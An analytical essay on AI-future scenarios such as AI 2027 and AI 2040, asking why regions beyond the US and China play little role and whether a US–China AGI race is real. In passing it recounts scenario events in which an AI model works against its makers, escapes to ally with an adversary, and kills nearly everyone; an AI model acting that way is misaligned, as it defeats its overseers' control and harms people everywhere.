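# The US–China race and the missing regions in scenarios of advanced AI

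## What AI scenarios are and how they are made

A scenario of advanced AI is a dated story about how artificial intelligence could develop over the coming years, in which each event helps to cause the next. Its writers offer it for debate rather than as a prediction. Research groups, governments and international bodies have all published scenarios, and the best-known ones in English are mainly about the United States and China. In these stories, American companies build the most capable systems, Chinese companies follow a few months behind, and what happens to everyone else depends on how the two governments handle the contest. Europe, India, the Gulf states, Africa and Latin America either react to events or do not appear.

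Whether that is a defect depends partly on what a scenario is for. People use the word "scenario" loosely, so it needs to be distinguished from some related terms.

### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A forecast gives the probability of a stated event, such as a 30 percent chance that some company automates most of its own programming by the end of 2028. Once that date arrives, anyone can check whether the event happened and score the forecaster. A scenario may contain hundreds of events without giving a probability for any of them.

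The two are easy to confuse, as the reception of *AI 2027* showed. AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published the story in April 2025. In it, AI far exceeds human ability by the end of 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". The year 2027 had been its modal, or single most likely, year, and its median estimates were somewhat later. The median falls after the mode when the later years together hold enough of the probability. Someone can give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think such AI will more likely than not arrive after 2029.

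*AI 2027* is a hybrid of scenario and forecast. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *Our first project*, calls it a "scenario forecast" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Jasmine Sun in an interview that most fiction is written to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen.

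Foresight, by contrast, is the organised study of several possible futures, usually to prepare a government or institution for choices. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a foresight manual from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), contrasts foresight with forecasting models, which project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works and so become less reliable as the system changes. Foresight practitioners compare how a policy would fare in several possible futures, which they call stress-testing. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) did this for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, using four scenarios of how AI might advance or slow down. People who use such a set of scenarios don't expect any one of them to come true in full.

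A government plan states a goal. The White House's AI plan, for example, is titled "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out. That title describes an outcome the US government wants and isn't evidence of what will happen. GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) similarly distinguishes long-term targets, such as net zero emissions by 2050, from the work of imagining what could derail them.

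A recommendation is harder to spot when it takes the form of a story, in which a writer describes a good future and the steps that readers ought to take towards it. Foresight practitioners do this openly, using the terms visioning (agreeing on a future that people want) and backcasting (working back from it to the present). Without such a label, it can be hard to tell a scenario from a recommendation, even when the writers take care to separate them. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading company races on and one in which it slows down, and a reader could easily take the more hopeful one as advice. *AI 2027* states that it is not a roadmap and does not endorse many of the choices in either branch, but it does consider the "slowdown" choice better than the "race" one.

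### Terms that the scenarios share

Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Analysts measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In its scenario, a fictional company builds data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, about five hundred times as much.

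Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so what counts as frontier changes every few months. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of improving AI. Scenario writers care about it more than almost anything else because AI progress might then speed itself up, and a small lead might become a large one. AI Futures Project expresses this effect as a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, but it covers only progress from better algorithms. The group thinks this is about half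 of current AI progress, with the other half coming from more compute. In the group's summary of the story, the multiplier climbs from 4, when AI codes better than any human, to 2,000 at superintelligence. Other writers use different thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts AI research as automated once AI agents can make the entire process at least three times faster.

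### One chain of events

There are two main ways of building a scenario. *AI 2027* is the standard example of one of them, the single chain, in which each period follows from the one before. The group behind it wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, continuing until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and started over. The group says it was not aiming for any particular conclusion. It wrote the race ending first, then returned to the branching point and wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, which took several attempts. The text drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it readable.

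Writing a scenario requires concrete detail. Someone who writes that China steals an American model has to decide when, how big the file is and how good the company's security was, and may find that the theft is harder or easier than it sounded. Dated claims can also be checked later. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario, which the group credits with foreseeing sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The group concedes that the scenario also got many things wrong. This is the group's assessment of its own work, but others can check it against the 2021 text.

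A scenario becomes more uncertain with each step it adds. If six steps each have a three-in-four chance, given the ones before, the chance that all six happen is less than one in five. AI Futures Project says that its account up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends, and that later events are much harder to predict. It says the progress from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in its scenario.

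A chain, in which every period starts from the last one, probably has another weakness that matters more for the regions discussed here. If the writers give an actor nothing to do in the opening chapters, they have no obvious way to bring it into the later ones, however much its government might in reality have done by then.

### Sets of futures built on axes

The other method starts from what is uncertain. In its simplest form, as GO-Science teaches it, a workshop of at least eight to twelve people lists the forces that could change their field and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. Those that rank high on both are called critical uncertainties. The group turns each of these into an axis between two extreme outcomes, then crosses two independent axes to make four quadrants. The participants describe what life is like in each quadrant, name it and write it up as a scenario. The World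 Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) is a simple example. It crosses how far AI advances with how well workers' skills develop to give four versions of 2030.

Two axes are few for a subject like AI, so larger studies use more and then narrow down the combinations. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds on a 2023 exercise in which more than 70 experts considered five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Taking two extremes for each gives 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the inconsistent combinations, a procedure called morphological analysis. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, GO-Science separated the effect on jobs from adoption, making six uncertainties, and again wrote five narratives. They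 range from a world where progress slows and causes little disruption to one where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The Centre for Future Generations took this approach further to develop the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Its team began with 25 factors and kept the nine that would matter most to decisions and depended least on one another. It turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a definition, which gave 512 possible combinations. The team removed combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which outside experts then helped to revise.

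Choosing which futures to discard involves judgements that are easy to miss. For instance, the team discarded every future in which the United States and China are in an AI arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments were unlikely to make AI a national security priority without such research. That is debatable, since the United States restricted chip exports to China well before any AI system could do research. However, the Centre means something bigger by a race, with state projects of more than $10 billion on both sides.

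Neither organisation says how likely its futures are. GO-Science treats likelihood as outside its scope, and the Centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it so that readers would attend to each possibility. This is reasonable for testing a policy, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what to expect. Libarynth's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a practitioners' guide, adds that the two-axis technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. If the present looks like a contest between two countries, the axes are likely to as well. Two of the Centre's nine questions name the United States and China, asking whether the American lead is under a year and whether both governments have launched huge projects to outdo each other. A third names the European Union as a necessary party to a global safety agreement. India or Brazil could be among the twenty or more parties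 to that agreement, but none of the nine definitions mentions either country.

### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones in AI model performance. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. A gap in points is hard to interpret, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back slightly, so analysts often translate the gap into time. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, puts it at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware cites a similar figure from the research group Epoch AI and considers nine months possible,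 now that Washington has tightened access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of only about 3 percent, the smallest on record. This figure compares scores, so it does not flatly contradict a lag of some months, but it gives a very different impression. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that over the past year evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind while commentators kept describing China as catching up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, a field in which GO-Science now ranks China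 first. A few companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, train general-purpose models of their own.

### Leaving most of the world out

Given that frontier, scenario writers naturally begin with the United States and China, and it is hard to include many more of the world's nearly 200 states. In a set built on yes-or-no questions, each new question doubles the number of combinations. Adding one question each for Europe, India, the Gulf, Africa and Latin America would increase the Centre for Future Generations' total from 512 combinations to 16,384, and the team wanted no more than ten storylines, for fear of overwhelming its readers. In a scenario that follows a single chain of events, the writers have to decide what each added government does in every period and have grounds for thinking it would do that.

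So scenario writers leave things out, including developments they find plausible. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Although it did not think these futures unlikely, it thought policymakers would find it more useful to read about misuse. It also dropped from its list of core questions a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production is located, because the effects would show up through other factors such as the arms race. It acknowledges that its group of 20 outside experts may have under-represented some perspectives.

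GO-Science, a British government office, included no British policy interventions in its five futures. This omission makes sense because officials will test British policies against the futures and would learn little if those policies were already included. Users of the set know about the gap and fill it in themselves.

GO-Science tells beginners that there are always more possible scenarios than an exercise can include, so pointing out that one of them omits a country is a weak criticism by itself. But most omissions are not stated. When a scenario about who will control advanced AI leaves out a country, readers come away believing that nothing its government or companies might do would change the outcome. That may well be true of a small state with no chips, data centres or large market, but for other countries it is a substantial claim that nobody has argued for. Readers therefore need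 to ask which of a scenario's omissions would change its outcome.

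## What it means for a region to be left out

People who complain that AI scenarios leave out most of the world may mean any of three things. Some mean that too few scenarios come from writers in their region. Some think the scenarios underrate what their region could do. Others object that people there have to live with decisions they have no say in. Each complaint can be right when the other two are wrong, and each needs its own evidence.

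### Complaints about authorship, influence and voice

The complaint about authorship concerns who writes scenarios and whose decisions the scenarios are meant to inform. To support it, a critic has to count the scenarios by writers in a region or with its governments and companies as main characters. A critic who searches only in English will probably undercount, though some exist even in English. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a Canadian institute, *Europe 2031* is about what happens to Europe, and the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations are also European work. A new scenario by a writer in Lagos would partly answer this complaint, even if the writer concluded that Nigeria could not affect the outcome.

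Changing which country wins the race doesn't bring the missing regions into a scenario. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, posted on the English-language forum LessWrong, still has the United States and China as its two main characters, although China edges ahead by producing more robots and chips and then wins a war fought mostly with drones.

The complaint about influence is harder to prove because it concerns the world as well as the text. The critic has to show that the region controls something AI developers need or fear, that its government or companies could realistically use it, and that they would do so in time to alter the outcome. Many critics only list a region's assets, which addresses just the first point. Scenario writers may know that a country has cheap electricity or a huge market and still judge, perhaps correctly, that its government would not use these assets in time.

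A critic can complain that a region has no voice in a story while accepting that it has no influence. The evidence is what happens to people in the region and whether anyone from there gets to decide, bargain or refuse. But a story in which two governments settle the future of eight billion people may be meant as a warning, so the critic also needs some sign that the writers see nothing wrong with the arrangement.

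### Four roles and a deletion test

A region can have one of four roles in a scenario. It is an actor if its choices change the plot. It is a site if important events happen there, or depend on something located there, but others make the choices. It is a bystander if it reacts but its reaction has no effect on the plot. It is absent if the writers never mention it.

One way to assign these roles is to remove the region from the story in two steps and see whether the ending changes. The first step is to remove only the region's choices, so that its government and companies do nothing throughout the story but its factories and people stay where they are. If the ending changes, the region is an actor. If it doesn't, the second step is to remove the place as well. The region is a site if that changes the ending and a bystander if it doesn't.

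China is clearly not left out of *AI 2027*, because its choices change what happens. Without them, nobody would steal the leading American company's model, and no rival would be two months behind the company in October 2027. The people who want to keep developing AI at full speed would then lose their main argument.

The test doesn't show whether a region fails because the writers underrated it or because it really is powerless. It also takes some guesswork, since nobody knows how the writers would have continued the scenario without a given country. And because it covers only the ending, it doesn't address the complaint about voice.

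### Allies and protesters in *AI 2027*

The main American company in *AI 2027* is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By May 2027, OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-3 to do its own research and has told a few American officials about it. America's allies are "out of the loop". OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it takes "deployment" to mean release outside the company, so the British learn nothing about Agent-3. A one-sentence footnote covers the European Union, which is similarly behind because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there.

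Both governments are uninformed because of the same loophole, which lets companies withhold information about models they use only internally. The scenario came out two years before the events of May 2027, so British and European officials would have had time to demand this information. OpenBrain might have refused, but the scenario doesn't show anyone asking.

In August the White House shares useful information with its partners in Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also gives them limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3. It does this to build goodwill in case of a conflict, but nothing later in the story depends on that goodwill.

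The largest diplomatic protest comes in October, after a newspaper reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The scenario covers the protest in one sentence, in which European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China.

A joint committee of OpenBrain managers and US officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Worried researchers argue for stopping, while others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close behind. Nobody mentions the summits. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the branch where AI kills almost everyone and 6–4 to slow down in the branch where humanity survives, a difference of two members' votes.

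The vote was so narrow that the protests could plausibly have mattered. Two officials, for instance, might have worried about losing allies or access to foreign suppliers. The scenario attributes the vote to slow down to other causes, public pressure and the committee's own fear that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. India, Israel and the Europeans are bystanders in this account, though small changes to the story would give them an active role.

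Russia comes slightly closer to affecting the outcome. Russian and Chinese propaganda bots add to the American backlash, and public pressure helps bring about the slowdown in one branch. But Americans had turned against OpenBrain well before the leak. In July, 60 percent disapproved of the company and 25 percent approved, so removing the Russian bots would probably not save Agent-4.

The story moves so fast that countries other than the US and China have little chance to affect it. A government that started building data centres in the middle of 2027 would finish too late. But at the slowest pace that AI Futures Project considers plausible, the events of that year would take about five years. That is enough time to build data centres, pass laws and change governments, so a writer who chose that pace would have much less reason to give other countries only a minor role.

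### Taiwan and the unnamed fifth

Taiwan is important throughout *AI 2027* but never acts. In mid-2026, members of China's ruling party discuss a blockade or invasion to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. Both sides move forces around the island in February 2027. That August, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Yet the scenario never shows Taiwan's government making a demand or TSMC turning away a customer.

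In the story, Taiwan is a site of chip production and makes no choices of its own. Without the island, American companies would lose most of their chips and probably the lead on which much of the plot depends.

An essay published by the Lowy Institute disagrees with people in San Francisco who believe that Beijing wants Taiwan for its AI chips. It points out that China has wanted the island for about seven decades, and that an army can't seize a chip factory by force. This is a useful correction about China's motives, but it only partly applies to *AI 2027*, where Chinese hawks want to deprive the Americans of chips. A blockade could do that without capturing a working factory. The essay does show how much of Taiwan's history is left out when a story treats the island only as a source of chips.

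In the scenario, American companies together have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China has 10 percent, which leaves about 20 percent with no named owner. Foreign Affairs reports almost the same division in the real world, with roughly 70 percent for American companies and around 10 percent for Chinese ones.

A fifth of the world's compute equals OpenBrain's share at that point in the story and is double China's. If a single government controlled it, the scenario would have a third contender. That is very unlikely, since the chips presumably belong to many owners in many countries and a good part of them must be busy with ordinary services. Even inside the United States, AI 2027 estimates that the government could easily combine only 50 of the country's 70 percentage points. In the slowdown ending, the president can use an American law, the Defense Production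 Act, to move rival companies' compute to OpenBrain, but no comparable law applies across borders.

A critic could start from the missing 20 percent, but it does not by itself show that the writers misjudged anyone's influence. The critic would also have to find out who owns the chips, whether the owners could combine them, and whether the United States could stop them by cutting off new supplies.

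In AI 2027, US officials fear that an AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. A footnote compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which Hernán Cortés joined forces with Tlaxcala and other rivals of the Aztec capital, then destroyed the city with armies made up mostly of local people. In that comparison, the smaller powers decide the war. By the same logic, a country with no frontier AI of its own could become very important by sheltering one that had escaped. AI 2027 doesn't pursue this possibility, and the only partner that OpenBrain's AI finds abroad is China's AI.

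### The rest of the world in the two endings

In the race ending, the United States and China fill their arsenals with AI-designed weapons while the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror". The two countries' AIs then arrange a sham peace. By late 2029 their special zones for robot factories are overcrowded, so new zones open around the world, and other countries readily agree because early investors have become enormously rich. Much of the world becomes a site for these factories, although its consent is so easy to obtain that its choices hardly matter. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone to free up space. The ending is a very clear example of the complaint about voice, because people in every country die as a result of decisions made by two governments, a few companies and their AIs.

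The slowdown ending includes more regions. In February 2028, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" and some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but their capabilities remain insufficient. The Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily" as they recognise that they are becoming irrelevant. None of these reactions leads to anything. Africa and South America appear nowhere else in the main story.

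Russia is the strangest case, because it is a nuclear-armed state that makes a threat and then drops out of the plot. The scenario refers to the argument that nuclear deterrence has a parallel in AI when China considers going to war. Proponents of one version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, expect that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, with methods ranging from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They have "AI superpowers" in mind, but a government can have the hackers or missiles needed for sabotage without having a leading AI company. If the argument is right, Russia could be an actor too.

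Later in this ending, a basic income and foreign aid end poverty in developing countries. Pro-democracy protests in China lead to an AI-assisted coup, similar events occur elsewhere, and countries join a world government that has United Nations branding but is plainly under American control. People in poor countries become much better off, but they appear in the scenario only as recipients.

AI Futures Project raises this problem in its scenario, where the committee that controls the American AI wonders whether the system should balance the interests of all humans or just those of Americans, and mostly avoids answering. It also discusses at length whether such a committee would ever give up its power, but focuses on the committee, the US Congress and the public that elects Congress. It doesn't consider what Brazilians or Indians might do about a government they didn't choose.

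### What other countries do in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario in which the two powers make a deal. Decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, so when its writers give a country no role, they are not only judging how much power it has but also choosing who ought to decide. The complaint about voice therefore applies with more force.

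Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, speaking only for himself. The Americans in the story make only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they normally would. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Together they raise the limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans, to work on making it safe.

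Other countries join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Alexander considers their participation a courtesy, since he thinks other governments could achieve little with AI by themselves. By his account, the ending would be the same without them.

His description of the chip supply suggests otherwise. He writes that all the important chip designers and factories, including TSMC's factories in Taiwan, are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two powers tell these companies which customers they may supply. If Taiwan's government refused, or asked for a real vote in exchange, the plan would be in trouble. Plan A treats Taiwan merely as a site because the writers assume that it will comply. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical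 Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that even the two powers would agree. He argues that access to algorithms and time to catch up might win China over, but that Washington would probably reject a deal that granted them.

Existing chips pose a similar difficulty. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of them, and they estimate that a cheating government would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with the remaining 1.5 percent. But on current figures, about 20 percent of the world's compute belongs to neither American nor Chinese companies. If the owners of just a tenth of that refused to take part, 2 percent of the total would be outside the system. The two powers would know about an open refusal, unlike a hidden data centre, and could pressure whoever was responsible. But they would need the consent of other governments or the means to coerce them, and Alexander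 doesn't discuss which.

Other countries would also matter more as time passed. Alexander expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware a university might own. Once anyone could hide such a project, the United States and China could no longer enforce the deal by watching each other. He uses this as a reason to finish within a few decades, but it is equally a reason for the two governments to want willing partners in the meantime.

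The rules in AI 2040 Plan A would apply to people everywhere. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the United States, China "and by extension the rest of the world" agreeing to a pause, with every country declaring its computing infrastructure. On who sets the rules, a critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes a passage in which a majority of nations judges whether a training practice is unsafe, with each vote "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic considers this a way for the strong to use force in a well-informed way.

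That may be too pessimistic. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 45 percent of the votes, China 30 percent and all other countries 25 percent. The two powers could outvote the rest whenever they agreed, but when they disagreed, the others could give either side a majority by voting together. The others would then be actors in the disputes most likely to break up the deal. If the United States had more than half the votes, though, nobody else's would matter, so a lot depends on how the plan measures clout.

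In a summary of an interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that Plan A would allow time to spread AI's benefits and avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands. The plan might well do more for people in poor countries than an uncontrolled race would, but it would also leave them relying on two governments to keep their promises.

The roles in the following table are an interpretation, and AI Futures Project does not use these categories.

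| Role | Result of the test | In the 2027 story | In the 2040 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The ending changes without its choices | United States, China | United States, China |
| Site | The ending changes only without the place itself | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Bystander | It appears, but the ending stays the same | Britain and other Five Eyes allies, the EU, India, Israel, Russia; in the slowdown ending also the Middle East, Africa and South America | Countries that join as observers |
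| Absent | There is nothing to remove | Japan, South Korea | None, as the rules cover every country |

### Strategies with China as the only rival

Policy writers often start with the same two countries. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays published before either scenario, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to keep its lead over China and expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI work. In his account, allied democracies would join an American-led coalition. He discussed the Middle East mainly as a location for data centres, and argued that American companies should not build their largest ones there because he considered it dangerous.

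Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the US government, take a more systematic approach in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on putting existing AI to use. The two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman advise American officials to test every policy against several of them.

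One of the three questions is therefore about China, and none is about any other country. Sullivan and Feldman explain that China is currently America's dominant competitor at the frontier, and that the framework would need to change if others emerged. That is a fair reason in a tool for American strategy, but it treats competing at the frontier as the only reason to give a country its own question. Their descriptions of the eight worlds suggest other reasons.

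In the world where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports as far as it can. The paper calls coordination with allies essential, because China could otherwise get around the controls. If so, the allies are actors, because their choices can change the outcome.

In another world, AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman describe this as a "diffusion race", in which the United States and China compete to get their systems into use around the world. The winner depends on what governments and companies in other countries buy. Sullivan and Feldman discuss how Washington could reach these customers first, with finance and systems adapted to each region. They don't ask whether the customers might play the two sellers off against each other, use both or build on free models. Adding a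 fourth question, whether importing countries can choose for themselves, would turn the eight worlds into sixteen, and some of the new ones would probably require quite different American policy.

The framework has readers in the countries it leaves out. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, has published a summary of it. Mexican officials could apply the questions about progress and copying, but the question about China would help them less than one about the United States.

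An August 2026 report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also focuses on the United States and China. It defines its phases by which of the two has artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), from neither to both, and examines what policymakers would face in each. Its recommendations are for American and allied policymakers, although no phase depends on what the allies have.

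### How the writers answer

AI Futures Project presents its 2027 story as one plausible path, admits that much of it is guesswork and invites other scenarios, "especially from people who disagree". It suggests that AI companies sketch ten-page scenarios of what they are aiming for, starting from the present or branching off from part of the 2027 story. Critics elsewhere could do the same, for example by starting with the October 2027 vote and working out what Europe and India would have to threaten or offer to change two people's minds.

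The invitation is a good answer to the complaint about authorship, but accepting it takes resources. The group spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040* and describes its scenarios as "megaprojects". A ten-page branch would take far less work, but it would keep the original's opening chapters, in which other countries do almost nothing.

The invitation doesn't answer the complaint about influence, but Kokotajlo has made a stronger claim that does address it. He told Lawfare that *AI 2027* is also a projection for the whole world, because AI becomes so important that everything else "gets steamrolled by it". On this view, *AI 2027* gives other countries little space because its writers judged that nothing those countries did would matter. That could be right, but the story supports it unevenly. It gives detailed figures for China's chips, data centres and distance behind the United States,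 says only that Europe's capabilities are insufficient, and doesn't assess India at all.

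## Whether the United States and China are in a race

Many of the scenarios and strategies described so far center on the United States and China because their writers think the two countries are racing each other. In *AI 2027*, for example, fear of losing to China is the main argument against slowing down. If the two governments want different things from AI, that argument is much weaker, and other countries may have more room to act than they do in these scenarios.

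### What makes a contest a race

A race has at least two competitors, a shared finish line and a prize for finishing first. The competitors also respond to each other, speeding up when a rival gets close. Critics of the AI race idea mostly dispute its strong version, which holds that the American and Chinese governments are both trying to be first to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the winner would dominate the loser for good.

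Countries can compete hard without racing in this sense. Companies that compete for customers can all make money, and they have to win those customers again the next year. Military rivals may arm against each other for decades without reaching a point where one side has won, and a country that gets a weapon second can still deter the one that got it first. In a contest over adoption, such as the "diffusion race" that Sullivan and Feldman describe, the country that invented the technology can easily lose.

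American officials often use "race" to mean a competition over whose technology the world adopts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. The Transformer article is a history of the race idea, and its writer has also co-written a paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the main critics of that idea.

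A government that wants customers may sell chips to its rival to keep the rival's developers dependent on them, while a government racing to AGI would keep the chips for itself. The United States has allowed some chip sales to China and blocked others.

### How the idea took hold in Washington

In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. This was a goal for an industry, and other countries could meet it too, but Americans in defence and technology took it as a challenge. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government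 money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Companies soon used the same argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds that Zuckerberg had prepared notes warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

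Defence contractors wanted more government spending on AI. One of them, the data company Scale AI, won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then head of the company, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The Biden administration turned the idea into a strategy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The administration introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Over the next two years, many officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would keep its lead.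 In late 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, although Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that this view had not yet had much effect on American military or industrial policy.

Such slogans became more common in 2025. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without "European-style regulations". In its proposals for the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for measures ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. The first line of the finished plan describes the United States as being in a race for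 "global dominance" in AI.

Many people gained from the story of a race between the United States and China, which doesn't make it false. Companies used it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If the same claim can support both positions, it probably contains little information about what China is doing.

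### Why critics call the race a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued against the strong version in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, first circulated in 2025. He wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They add that some who promote the story probably believe it, and that others may be exaggerating on purpose.

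On this view, the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mainly between American companies. Several of them have named AGI as their goal, and each has reason to hurry when another releases a better model. American companies also attract more investment. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI. He sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

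The Chinese government's main AI strategy is about adoption too. The State Council published the strategy, called AI Plus, in August 2025, with targets of over 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet Plus plan of 2015, it aims to spread the use of a technology across the economy, most urgently to support economic growth and cope with demographic change. China is not competing with any other country to reach these targets, and it could meet them with models several months behind the American ones, whatever the United States builds first.

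Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, a step Transformer describes as necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries came to use regardless of who had them first.

Even Chinese scientists who want AGI may have a different kind of system in mind. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, argues that AGI will need a body and the ability to act in the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, argues the same and doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI.

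But China's choice may partly reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that China's strengths are in industry, specialised data and mid-level talent. With fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale and AGI. This is less reassuring than a settled lack of interest in AGI, because the laboratories could change course if they had more chips or money.

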